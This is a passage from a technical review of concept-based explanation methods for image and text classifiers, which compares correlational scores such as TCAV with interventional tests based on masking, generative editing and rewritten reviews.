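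Many fast generators have only one direction of change per classifier, so a "blond hair" edit may also alter makeup and gender. To avoid this, Bender and colleagues take a picture's representation in a frozen vision model, move it along one direction from a large dictionary, and have a diffusion model draw the result. They then rerun the classifier and check that the intended component changed.

They applied this to a classifier of freight cars and passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. One direction that repeatedly flipped the decision had the automatic label "tracks". The edited pictures showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. The label can therefore be wrong even when the edit is clean, so somebody has to compare the original and edited pictures before reporting which concept the classifier uses.

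### Four ways to change a picture

Generative editing is one of four common options, and the right choice depends on the concept.

| Method | What stays fixed | What it disturbs | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering a 3D scene | Every setting the auditor leaves alone | Realism, since the pictures are computer graphics | Existing photographs, and anything nobody has modelled |
| Generative editing | Only what the editor manages to preserve | Fine texture, and concepts that usually accompany the target | Concepts the editor cannot separate, or cannot change by a precise amount |
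| Masking | Every pixel outside the mask | The hidden area, which becomes a patch unlike any real scene | Anything without a location, such as lighting or mood |
| Replacing a part | Every pixel outside the part | Edges, shading and scale where the new part joins the picture | Lighting and mood again, and parts with no suitable replacement |

Re-rendering gives the most control. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), the researchers can separately change the 3D objects in a scene (such as a school bus and a pedestrian), the lighting, the background and the camera settings. *3DB* (2021) places 3D objects in 408 photographed environments. The background affected the classification of an orange or a lemon much more than that of a tennis ball. The effect of size also depended on the background. An orange enlarged to twice its size was usually easy to recognise, but not in one well-lit mountain scene.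 An average effect of background or size would not show that failure.

Even complete control over a scene doesn't guarantee that only the intended concept changes. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) uses 500 groups of rendered scenes, each with one correct picture and ten altered ones, for example with an object lifted or a shadow from the wrong light. A network could detect these alterations from traces of the rendering, so the benchmark matches the size of the altered region and the strength of the change across types of alteration. The paper states that these checks do not rule out every shortcut.

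A generative editor can change age, weather or lighting in a real photograph, but the auditor has to check what else it changed. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automate this check for edits made with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. They locate the target object, line up the original and edited images, and accept the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the target region changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. Retrying once fixes about a fifth of the failed edits, and they discard the rest.

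The outside limit seems generous, since an accepted edit can change nearly a third of the background. A stricter limit would discard more pictures, and the rest might be those where the concept is easy to isolate. A test for local change would also reject valid lighting edits, which should affect the whole picture.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds human checks. For one of its two datasets, the researchers use a reference picture to change a part of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. For the other, they remove every instance of an object, such as an umbrella, from a scene. A classifier first checks that the object is gone, and then a person inspects every pair the researchers keep.

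Editing can also test a correlational score. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses an image model to remove a concept from a class's pictures, then recalculates the concept's importance. If the importance stays high, the score may come from something else in the pictures, or the image model may have left traces of the concept.

Masking is easy and leaves the rest of the image untouched, and Tokas and colleagues use it to obtain the reference values for their attribution scores. But it only works for concepts that occupy a region. An auditor can cover a smile, but not the cheerful mood of a party, which also depends on the colours, the poses and the light. Covering everything that contributes to the mood would leave little of the image to classify.

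Replacing a part still gives the classifier a complete object. But the replacement may differ in sharpness or angle, so the auditor should also swap in an equivalent part from the same class to see how much the swap alone changes the output.

### When the output responds to the edit

The main objection to all these methods is that an edited image may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output may then change because the image is unusual rather than because the concept was removed.

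*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that masking parts of an image can seriously distort a classifier's predictions. The researchers blacked out small square patches in photographs and ran the altered photographs through a ResNet-50. The network classified a partly hidden flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. After they had removed a quarter of the picture, most predictions were unrelated to what the picture showed.

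The colour used to fill hidden regions also affects the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method that scores the importance of image regions by hiding them, with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top regions agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. An auditor who switched from black to grey could therefore reach a different conclusion about what the network uses.

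Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process a picture as a set of patches, and the auditor can leave some out instead of painting over them. With patches missing, the transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. But leaving out patches helps only with concepts that fill whole patches. For example, leaving out the patches that contain a thin ruler also removes the skin around it.

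### Retraining, filling in and matched controls

One reply to the objection is to make the altered pictures normal by training on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that an importance score ranks highest from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures how far accuracy falls. In an artificial test with 16 features, only four of them informative, a deliberately reversed ranking put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy held until all 12, or 75% of the features, were gone, as it should have.

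However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that ROAR evaluates new parameters, not the original ones. It therefore measures whether the remaining pixels are enough to learn the task, which is a serious limitation for our question. Suppose a skin classifier relies entirely on rulers. If we remove all the rulers and retrain, the new network may learn to use the shape of the mole and be just as accurate. Judging by ROAR, rulers would then seem not to matter, although the original classifier used nothing else.

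As a related remedy, Jain and colleagues trained networks with half of the patches randomly missing, which reduced the ResNet's bias. A developer could do this before an audit, but an auditor who retrained a finished classifier this way would be testing a different network.

Imputation keeps the original network and fills the gap with something more plausible. The fill also has to hide the gap's outline, because a black patch in the shape of a ruler still shows that there was a ruler. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how an earlier method, ROAD, interpolates the missing pixels and adds some noise so that the shape of the mask reveals less about the class.

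A generative model can remove a whole object from an image by painting background in its place. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time from driving scenes this way. It uses this method instead of black patches, blur or pasted covers because the result stays closer to the tested model's usual data, and concludes that changes in the output can therefore be read as responses to the missing object. That is reasonable if the edit succeeds, but a removed car may leave its shadow on the road, and the painted background may contain something new.

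The third response is to measure the disturbance from the edit itself and compare it with the effect of the concept. For a mask, the auditor can hide a random region of the same size and shape. For a generator, the auditor can regenerate the image without requesting a change. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses this last test, called composition, along with tests of reversibility (undoing an edit should restore the original) and effectiveness (the requested change should appear).

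*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) has the most careful example of a matched control. The paper audits frozen networks that detect crimes and accidents in video. Its system works on features that an encoder extracts from the video. The system lists the people and objects involved, their actions and the outcomes, deletes chosen entries, and uses a diffusion model to regenerate the features from the remaining entries.

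For six detectors tested on one set of videos, deleting the chains of events that led to an outcome lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 6.8 points, measured by AUC (how well a detector ranks the frames). Deleting the same number of random entries changed AUC by between −1.5 and 1.1 points, although it moved the features about as far. Regenerating the features without deleting anything lowered AUC by at most 0.3 points. So neither the regeneration nor the size of the change to the features explains the larger drop.

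They then trained a generator with an extra objective that pushed its reconstructions apart when it deleted important entries. With this generator, random deletions caused drops of 9.6 to 42.5 points, and deleting important entries caused a clearly larger drop for only one of the six detectors. Without the random deletions as a control, the large drops could have been mistaken for evidence that the detectors relied strongly on the deleted events.

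D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's preferred system still has a similar problem at an earlier stage. The network that encodes the list was also trained to separate important deletions from unimportant ones, partly using labels marking which videos were abnormal. Without that objective, important and random deletions had the same small effect. They therefore interpret the score as dependence on the content their list encodes, "and not as the removal of a concept". A matched control can rule out an edit's size as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the edit changed the concept it is named for.

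### Should the concept's effects change too?

Even with a perfect image editor, we have to decide which other features should change along with the concept. For example, when we make a young person look old, we can let their hair turn grey or keep its original colour. Letting it turn grey gives the total effect of age, including any effect through hair colour. Keeping the original colour gives the direct effect, which leaves out any effect through hair colour.

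This choice can determine whether a concept seems important. Suppose half of all irregular moles and a tenth of regular moles have a ruler beside them, and a classifier outputs 0.9 if there is a ruler and 0.1 if there isn't, whatever the mole looks like. Changing regular moles into irregular ones without adding or removing rulers has no effect on the output.

Suppose doctors add rulers *because* a mole looks irregular. If we make moles irregular and let that change affect whether rulers are added, the share of pictures with a ruler rises from 10% to 50%, and the average output rises from 0.18 to 0.50. Irregularity then has a total effect of 0.32, even though the classifier ignores it. But the same photographs could come from a specialist clinic that uses more rulers and also sees more irregular moles. Making a mole irregular would then not add a ruler, and the total effect would be zero.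 We can't tell from the photographs alone which explanation is correct.

If reliance means that the output changes when only the concept changes, we should measure the direct effect. However, holding everything else fixed can produce pictures that rarely or never occur, such as a lamp whose shadow falls the wrong way. Measuring the total effect lets related concepts change too, which keeps the pictures more natural but combines the influence of several concepts. Reducing one problem therefore tends to make the other worse.

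Some image editors now take a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and when they change a concept, they also update its effects. In *Causal-Adapter*'s simplest test, the pictures show a pendulum, a light and a shadow, so moving the light should move the shadow but not the pendulum. Without a graph, moving the light also moved the pendulum. The error in the shadow's length after the light moved was 0.235 without a graph, 0.104 with an incorrect graph and 0.051 with the correct one.

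Nobody has a complete causal graph for ordinary photographs. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, Komanduri and Wu (2026) use a vision-language model to list the concepts in a picture, draw the causal arrows between them and work out what else should change when one is edited. A diffusion model then makes those changes and is meant to preserve the rest. This makes causal editing much easier to use, but a plausible arrow can still be wrong, and the error would then become part of the measured effect.

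### An importance score that depends on a causal graph

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show the consequences for an importance score. They trained two classifiers on CelebA, one for whether a person looks young and one for whether a person looks attractive. They used StarGAN to edit the faces and a causal graph to decide which other concepts should change. Their score is the probability of sufficiency, which for a concept C and a yes-or-no prediction ŷ is

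P(ŷ would be 1 if we set C = 1, given that C = 0 and ŷ = 0)

Among people who lack the concept and get the answer "no", this score is the share who would get "yes" if they had the concept. The same definition works with the values reversed. Unlike in the average causal concept effect, changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. But the score misses any change too small to alter the decision, so it can be zero even when the classifier partly relies on the concept.

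Among people the classifier called young, adding grey hair was sufficient to change the answer to "old" in 31.8% of cases, and adding glasses in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the answer much more often for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%). Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that StarGAN drew grey hair relatively poorly, which may have helped change the prediction in one of their examples. A comparison with a poorly drawn change to some other hair colour would have helped to show whether the classifier was responding to the grey hair or to the poor drawing.

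Bjøru and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for the attractiveness classifier. Arched eyebrows scored close to the maximum for influence towards "attractive", at 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. Yet adding arched eyebrows changed the answer from "not attractive" to "attractive" for only 3.4% of women and 0.3% of men, and *removing* them did so more often (8.5% and 21.4%). Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV direction. This is plausible, but the edits may also have had side effects. Adding beard stubble changed the answer to "attractive" for 13.9% of women, which is suspicious. Bjøru and colleagues also point out that StarGAN can make a person who is nearly old look younger when it is meant to change only something else.

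StarGAN and the classifiers also learned from the same dataset. If two concepts occur together in the data and only one is on the auditor's list, the generator may change both when it is meant to change only the listed one. An interventional score can then attribute the unlisted concept's effect to the listed one, as a correlational score can.

The graph's effect is clearest for one woman whom the classifier called young. When StarGAN made her look older without changing her hair or adding glasses, the classifier still called her young. With grey hair, glasses or both, it called her old. If the graph treats the concepts as independent, the probability that being old would change the answer is therefore zero. If the graph allows age to cause grey hair and glasses, the probability is 12.1%. Averaged over everyone the classifier called young, the probabilities were similar, at 96.6% with independent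 concepts and 97.2% with causal links.

Including a concept's effects on other features mattered more for makeup. Among young women without makeup whom the classifier called unattractive, adding makeup alone changed the classifier's answer in 35.3% of cases. Under the assumed graph, makeup can also make a nose look more pointed and eyebrows more arched. Including these effects raised the figure to 41.0% for the same classifier.

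Bjøru and colleagues also give a range of 40.1% to 44.2%, which covers every fully specified causal model that fits the graph and the data. But this range assumes that the graph's arrows are correct. The researchers chose the arrows' directions with help from a language model, and they made age and gender independent, even though the two are correlated in CelebA, because they judged that correlation spurious. They defend these choices as assumptions that an auditor should state openly.

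They prefer total effects because direct effects depend on which concepts are on the list. If age is the only concept listed, its whole influence is direct. If the list also includes every visible sign of age, changing age while holding those signs fixed changes nothing in the image, so the direct effect is zero. This is a good reason to say what was held fixed when reporting "the direct effect of age". It is less of a problem for a ruler, which an auditor can add or remove without deciding what else a ruler causes.

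## How closely do correlational scores agree with interventional ones on image classifiers?

An auditor who only wants to know which concepts matter most could accept a correlational score of the wrong size if it ranked the concepts correctly. Tokas and colleagues compared the rankings from TCAV scores and surrogate weights with a reference ranking they obtained by hiding each concept. The agreement was weak for faces and almost absent for everyday scenes, though some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the reference ranking.

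### Hiding a concept automatically

Tokas and colleagues also propose an interventional score, Hide and Seek, which needs no labelled concept pictures and no access to the inside of the classifier. For the concept "smiling" and the class "male", it works as follows.

1. SigLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space as CLIP does, turns the phrase "photo of a person smiling" into a vector. Two adjustments remove what all text vectors have in common and reduce the overlap between concepts.
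2. From a large collection, the method picks the 50 pictures most similar to this vector.
3. It splits each picture into patches and selects those whose similarity to the vector is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, usually about 7% of them. For a smile, they should cover the mouth.
4. It hides these patches in up to seven ways, such as blurring them, painting them black or reversing their hue. It keeps the version that moves SigLIP's vector for the picture most directly away from "smiling".
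5. It records how far the classifier's probability of "male" falls.

The score for the concept is

mean(M(x) − M(x̃)) / SD(M(x) − M(x̃))

where M(x) is the probability for the original picture, M(x̃) is the probability for the masked one, and SD is the standard deviation across pictures.

Tokas and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to penalise concepts that SigLIP represents badly, so the score no longer measures the size of the effect. Suppose hiding a smile lowers the probability by 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 1, while hiding a hat lowers it by 20 points with a standard deviation of 20. The smile scores 2 and the hat scores 1, and halving every effect would leave both scores unchanged. The division can therefore understate partial reliance. A concept that the classifier weighs alongside other evidence may matter a lot in borderline pictures and hardly at all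 in clear ones, which makes its effects vary and lowers its score.

Once SigLIP has found and hidden the face concepts, Hide and Seek takes 6–11 seconds to audit another classifier on the same pictures, compared with about 350–400 seconds for TCAV. Convenience is therefore a weaker argument for correlational scores than it used to be, at least for concepts that occupy a region of the picture.

### Faces and everyday scenes

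Tokas and colleagues trained three kinds of network on two datasets. On CelebA, the classes were "attractive" and "male", and the concepts were 26 other facial attributes. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, they used 20 classes and 103 concepts from Broden.

The reference ranking orders the concepts by the average fall in the class's probability when each concept's region is painted black in 100 pictures containing it. The outlines of the face regions came from existing annotations. For the scenes, the object detector Grounding DINO located each concept and a segmentation model traced its outline.

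The table shows the rank correlation between each method and the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The surrogates are three versions of a post-hoc concept bottleneck, each using a different network to supply the concept numbers.

| | TCAV | Surrogates | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.319 | 0.149–0.208 | 0.615 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.213 | 0.142–0.197 | 0.507 |
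| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.192 | 0.201–0.291 | 0.421 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.030 | 0.058–0.168 | 0.315 |
| COCO-Stuff, vision transformer | 0.085 | 0.018–0.211 | 0.342 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.117 | 0.059–0.214 | 0.257 |

The CelebA figures for ResNet-18 are averages over the two classes, but TCAV's correlation with the reference was much higher for "attractive" (0.478) than for "male" (0.160). With only 26 concepts, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.39 about 5% of the time. TCAV therefore agrees with the reference to some extent for "attractive", but its result for "male" and all the surrogate results, the highest of which was 0.320, could easily be due to chance.

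Even a perfect method would have a correlation below 1 with the reference, because the reference contains errors too. Hide and Seek intervenes in nearly the same way as the reference, yet the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.615 on faces and 0.315 on scenes. If noise in the reference causes all of this disagreement, dividing TCAV's correlation by Hide and Seek's gives a rough estimate of how well TCAV would agree with a noiseless reference. The result is about 0.52 for faces and 0.10 for scenes, so noise alone is unlikely to explain TCAV's poor result on scenes.

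The scene comparison also relies on a detector that may not locate every concept well. Tokas and colleagues tuned it on concepts that share a name with one of COCO's 80 labelled object types, and its boxes overlapped the human-drawn ones by 67% on average. This doesn't show how well the detector locates concepts that aren't objects, such as "black" and "blurry".

The scenes were also harder for TCAV because its concept examples came from Broden rather than the classifiers' training data. For the faces, they came from CelebA itself. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch on single-object pictures from the synthetic Elements dataset. Concept directions learned from visually different patterns detected 98% of concepts in pictures of the same kind but only 77% in the target pictures. Their average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.47, compared with 0.96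 for directions learned from the target pictures.

A surrogate built on these poor directions still classified every picture correctly, because its trained final layer compensated for them. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced that layer with the correct rule for working out the class from the concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

Even with perfect concept directions, TCAV would not reproduce the reference ranking, because it ignores the size of each effect. A low correlation therefore shows that TCAV is a poor substitute for this reference, but it does not show how much of the disagreement comes from correlated concepts.

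### A reference made by masking

Hide and Seek agrees best with the reference, possibly because both hide part of the picture and measure the fall in probability. Any artifact of masking can affect both in the same way. Neither subtracts the effect of hiding a random region of the same size, the control that D'Amicantonio and Bondarev used for video.

The reference can attribute an effect to the wrong concept. It measures the effect of "blond hair" by painting the hair black, so if the classifier relies on the hair's length or outline, the output will change and the change will be attributed to blondness. Hide and Seek can reverse the hue instead, which leaves the shape visible, but a fill that hides the hair altogether would cause the same error. A TCAV direction that separates blond people from others might be closer to the concept in this case, but the comparison would treat its disagreement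 with the reference as an error.

Tokas and colleagues also chose Hide and Seek's settings partly by their agreement with this reference. Some settings had little effect on the correlation. On faces, it was 0.603 with 15 pictures per concept and 0.594 with 100. The model used to find the concepts mattered far more. When CLIP replaced SigLIP, the correlation fell to between 0.237 and 0.409, depending on the adjustments to the text vectors. With both adjustments, as in the standard method, it was 0.237, below TCAV's 0.319. An auditor working with new pictures and no reference would have trouble choosing a model.

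The advantage over TCAV doesn't depend on drawing pictures from the same dataset as the reference. With faces from two other collections, the correlations were 0.571 and 0.463, both still higher than TCAV's. But this doesn't answer the main objection, because the method hides regions in those pictures too.

A reference made without masks, like the exact effects that Goyal and colleagues calculated for their generated pictures, would be more convincing.

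### The planted-block test

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge the objection and answer it with an experiment. They added a coloured block to the training pictures, in a fixed position and with a different colour for each class. For each dataset, they trained eleven classifiers, with the block in 0% to 100% of the pictures in steps of 10%. As the block becomes more common, a classifier can depend on it more and on real concepts less, so importance scores for the real concepts should fall.

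To track this shift, they used the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on pictures with blocks at the training rate. The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the rate rises. They averaged the absolute scores of all the real concepts for each classifier, then correlated these averages with the gaps across classifiers. A good method should give a positive correlation.

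| | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Surrogate (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Surrogate (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Surrogate (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek has a significant positive correlation on both datasets. Neither TCAV result is significant. The correlations for the CLIP and SigLIP surrogates change sign between datasets, while the ResNet-18 surrogate has a negative correlation on both. Its strong negative result on CelebA seems to come largely from the classifier trained with a block in every picture. That classifier's accuracy on clean pictures collapsed, and the surrogate's weights became very large.

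The appendix describes these correlations inconsistently. The text describes a correlation with clean accuracy across four planting rates, but the table's caption describes a correlation with the accuracy gap across eleven. The reported p-values show that eleven is correct, because a correlation of 0.85 has a p-value just under 0.001 across eleven points, as reported, but about 0.15 across four. They don't show whether the comparison used clean accuracy or the gap.

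If it was the gap, there is a further problem. When a share s of the test pictures has a block, the gap is

−s × (accuracy with the block − accuracy without it)

Suppose a classifier relies completely on the block at planting rates of 10% and above, and the block raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. The gap is then −2 points at the 10% rate and −10 points at the 50% rate, although the classifier responds to the block in the same way at both rates. So the gap depends on both how often the block appears and how strongly the classifier relies on it. A method whose scores fell for some other reason as the planting rate rose would also do well.

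Averaging over all the real concepts is a more serious limitation. If a method swapped the scores for smiling and eyeglasses in every classifier, the average would stay the same, so the method would pass the test, but an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion about both concepts. The test may also be unfair to TCAV, whose neutral score is 0.5. Unless the researchers first converted its scores to distances from 0.5, there is no reason to expect the average to fall when concepts lose their influence.

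The researchers also never scored the block itself, the one feature whose effect they could have measured without masking. They had the original photographs, so they could have run the classifier on each picture with and without its block. Both versions would resemble training pictures, except at the 0% and 100% rates. Comparing each method's score for the block with this measured effect would have answered the objection directly. The test is some evidence that Hide and Seek responds to a broad loss of reliance on real concepts, but it doesn't validate the ranking of individual concepts.

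### Skin classifiers trained to detect one concept

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues compared the two kinds of score without masks. They trained a diffusion model to draw moles with adjustable amounts of seven features from a dermatologists' checklist. For the interventional score, they raised one feature from 0 to 1, kept the other six settings and the starting noise fixed, and measured the change in a classifier's logit.

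The researchers tested this score on control classifiers trained to detect a single feature instead of melanoma. Their first control for the blue-whitish veil shows how hard it is to create a classifier that relies on a known feature. They trained it to separate pictures with high and low veil labels, but so few pictures had a veil that the two groups differed more in blood vessels and pigment network than in the veil. The interventional audit found that changing the vessels or the pigmentation moved this classifier's logit by 4.9, while changing the veil moved it by only 1.2, so the audit failed by the rule the researchers had set in advance. TCAV passed the same control, probably because its concept examples came from the same labels and contained the same mixture of features.

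To get better controls, they paired pictures that differed strongly in one feature but hardly at all in the other six. They trained four controls for each of four features, then checked whether each method picked out the right feature.

- The interventional audit succeeded for 16 of 16.
- A regression of the logit on all seven feature scores and the picture's average colour also succeeded for 16 of 16.
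- TCAV succeeded for 11 of 16.

TCAV failed on all four vision transformers but on only one of the twelve ResNets, so the architecture seems to matter a great deal. TCAV's scores were also unstable: when two classifiers differed only in their random start, their TCAV feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the interventional audit and 0.98 for the regression. Every TCAV run on the ResNets gave a score of exactly 0 or 1, because only linear steps follow the layer that Rahman and colleagues tested.

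The regression agreed perfectly with the intervention on these controls, but not on six classifiers trained to detect melanoma. It gave blood vessels the largest coefficient in all six, and scar-like areas (which dermatologists call regression structures) a negative one. In the interventional audit, adding vessels raised the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average, while adding scar-like areas raised it by 2.17 and adding pigmentation by 2.77.

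Rahman and colleagues convincingly explain why the agreement seen in the controls disappeared in the melanoma classifiers. The controls used paired pictures, which removed most of the correlation between the target feature and the others. With so little correlation left, measuring association gives nearly the same result as intervening, so the controls can't expose the main weakness of a correlational score. The melanoma classifiers learned from ordinary pictures, in which the features occur together.

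The classifiers probably do respond to blood vessels, however, as the regression suggested. The interventional score partly hid this because the edits also changed other features. Raising pigmentation increased the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations but the veil score by 7.2, and adding vessels weakened the pigment network. When Rahman and colleagues statistically separated these changes, the increase in vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while the accompanying changes in other features lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77.

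That separation relies on a regression too, and the changes it includes explain only 10–29% of the variance in the logit's response. The regression also failed to identify the target in two of the four controls for scar-like areas, so the disagreement about that feature remains unresolved.

The effect of editing an image also has to be compared with a baseline. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, and 11 of them responded more to pigmentation than to any other feature. Adjusted for how much each classifier's logits normally vary, the average pigmentation effect was 0.23 in these classifiers and 1.01 in those trained on the real labels. The second group's response to pigmentation is therefore probably more than a general sensitivity to darker pictures, but we learn little from the fact that pigmentation ranked first.

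### Rebuilding the output instead of changing the input

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) reject masking as a standard altogether. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, they argue that tests based on deleting concepts are unreliable, partly because the altered inputs may be unrealistic. They cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features by changing how it behaved on unrealistic inputs. In principle, a developer could use this attack to hide a classifier's reliance on rulers from a masking audit.

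Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the picture alone and asks whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the classifier's output. The estimated logit for class i is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the picture and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. Nothing in this sum is trained after the explanation has been produced. SURF compares the estimates with the classifier's real outputs for every class, both as logits and as probabilities. A probability error of 0.2 means that 20% of the total probability would have to move between classes to match the classifier.

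Because there is no independent standard for faithfulness, Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF by gradually making a perfect explanation worse. They started with the classifier's own final weights, using each weight vector's direction as the concept and its length as the importance. The probability error was 0 for this explanation, 0.862 when they randomised the importances, and 0.883 when they randomised the directions as well. An older measure that ignores importances still gave a perfect result when the importances were random. Another older measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, matched the classifier's top class for 98% of pictures with the random explanation but only 9% with the perfect one.

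They then evaluated seven methods that discover their own concepts, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The best, a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations using a few directions at a time), had a probability error of 0.195, and the worst had 0.932. Another method, ICE, agreed with the classifier's top class for 98.9% of pictures but badly misrepresented the classifier's confidence, with an error of 0.628.

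ICE uses TCAV to calculate its importances. In an earlier version of their work, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) kept ICE's directions but replaced its importances with ones fitted to the classifier's outputs. Agreement on the top class rose from 2% to 80%. A mismatch in overall scale can't explain the increase, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. TCAV scores therefore seem to work badly as weights, although TCAV was designed to show the direction of a concept's influence, not to reconstruct logits.

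SURF and an intervention can give opposite results for the same concept. Suppose a classifier responds only to irregular moles, and rulers have a correlation of 0.95 with irregular moles in the test pictures. An explanation based only on rulers can then reproduce 90% of the logit's variance (0.95²), even though adding a ruler to a picture doesn't change the logit. Conversely, suppose adding a ruler raises the melanoma probability by 0.05. An explanation that reports only this effect would be correct but would reproduce very little of the output.

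SURF also doesn't test whether the concepts are named correctly. If we swapped the labels "ruler" and "irregular mole" in an explanation, the explanation's error would stay the same. Because SURF assumes a linear step from concepts to output, it applies only to the network's final layer. A low error shows that a set of directions and weights accounts for the classifier's outputs on the test pictures, but to find out whether the classifier uses rulers, we still have to change the ruler in a picture and see whether the output changes.

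## Do concept scores for text classifiers match the effect of rewriting the text?

Rewriting text avoids several of the problems with editing pictures. A person can rewrite a restaurant review so that the food is bad instead of good, and the result is still an ordinary review, with no black patch or badly drawn hair that could affect the classifier's output. Someone still has to check whether the rewrite changed anything besides the food.

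### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the first large test of this kind, *CEBaB*. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, which gave 15,089 texts in all. For each rewrite, the workers made one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and tried to keep everything else the same. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter has four stars. If the lobster becomes terrible, the rating falls to two, and if the review no longer mentions the lobster, it falls to three. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and 99% of the rewrites got the intended label from a majority.

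The classifiers predict a probability for each star rating. For one review, the individual causal concept effect is

f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

where f is the list of probabilities. Averaging over all reviews with the same change gives the average causal concept effect defined earlier. An explanation method has to predict the individual effect without seeing the rewrite, and its error is the average distance between its predictions and the real effects. Abraham and colleagues use three distances: one compares only the direction of the change, one only its size, and one both.

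The main classifier was BERT, a language model fine-tuned to predict star ratings. Changing the food in a review from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. The same change for service raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and people's by 0.98, so BERT seems to give service more weight than readers do. All four aspects affected the rating, and no single aspect determined it. CEBaB can therefore test how well a method measures partial reliance, but not whether the method gives false positives for concepts the classifier ignores, because BERT ignored none of the four.

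### A simple baseline does best

The baseline finds a real review whose four aspects match those of the intended rewrite, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the matching review. Abraham and colleagues compared this baseline with six methods.

- The observed difference and TCAV work as before, except that TCAV reports the size of each derivative.
- S-Learner fits a regression of the classifier's output on all four aspects.
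- ConceptSHAP divides credit among several concept directions by the Shapley rule.
- INLP deletes from the activations whatever a linear probe can use to detect the aspect.
- CausaLM trains a second version of the model to forget the aspect.

These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better.

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
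| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Observed difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

No method beat the baseline on all three measures. The baseline and S-Learner both account for the other three aspects, and both did better on every measure than the observed difference, which ignores them. That fits the earlier finding that controlling for other concepts removes much of the error from correlation.

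However, the comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline and S-Learner, it doesn't use information about which way the aspect changes. Its concept direction for "food" also separated reviews that mention food from reviews that don't, so it could hardly distinguish good food from bad. TCAV's random-level score for direction shows that this version can't predict the effect of a rewrite, but a concept direction for "good food" might have done better.

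Some of every method's error also comes from the rewrites. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of separate rewrites of the same review with the same goal. The ratings within a pair usually differed by at most one star, but one star is more than the average effect of changing the noise level (0.72).

### Does stronger correlation make explanations worse?

CEBaB can't be used to test this, because it doesn't vary how strongly the aspects are correlated. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) did vary the correlation in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, but they used drawings for this test instead of text. Each drawing contained up to 15 shapes, and only five of the shapes determined the labels. They set the correlation between paired shapes to 0, 0.3 or 0.5 and trained one network at each level. They then used ConceptSHAP to discover concepts in the network's activations.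 They measured a concept's impact as the average change in output after they deleted it from a reconstruction of those activations.

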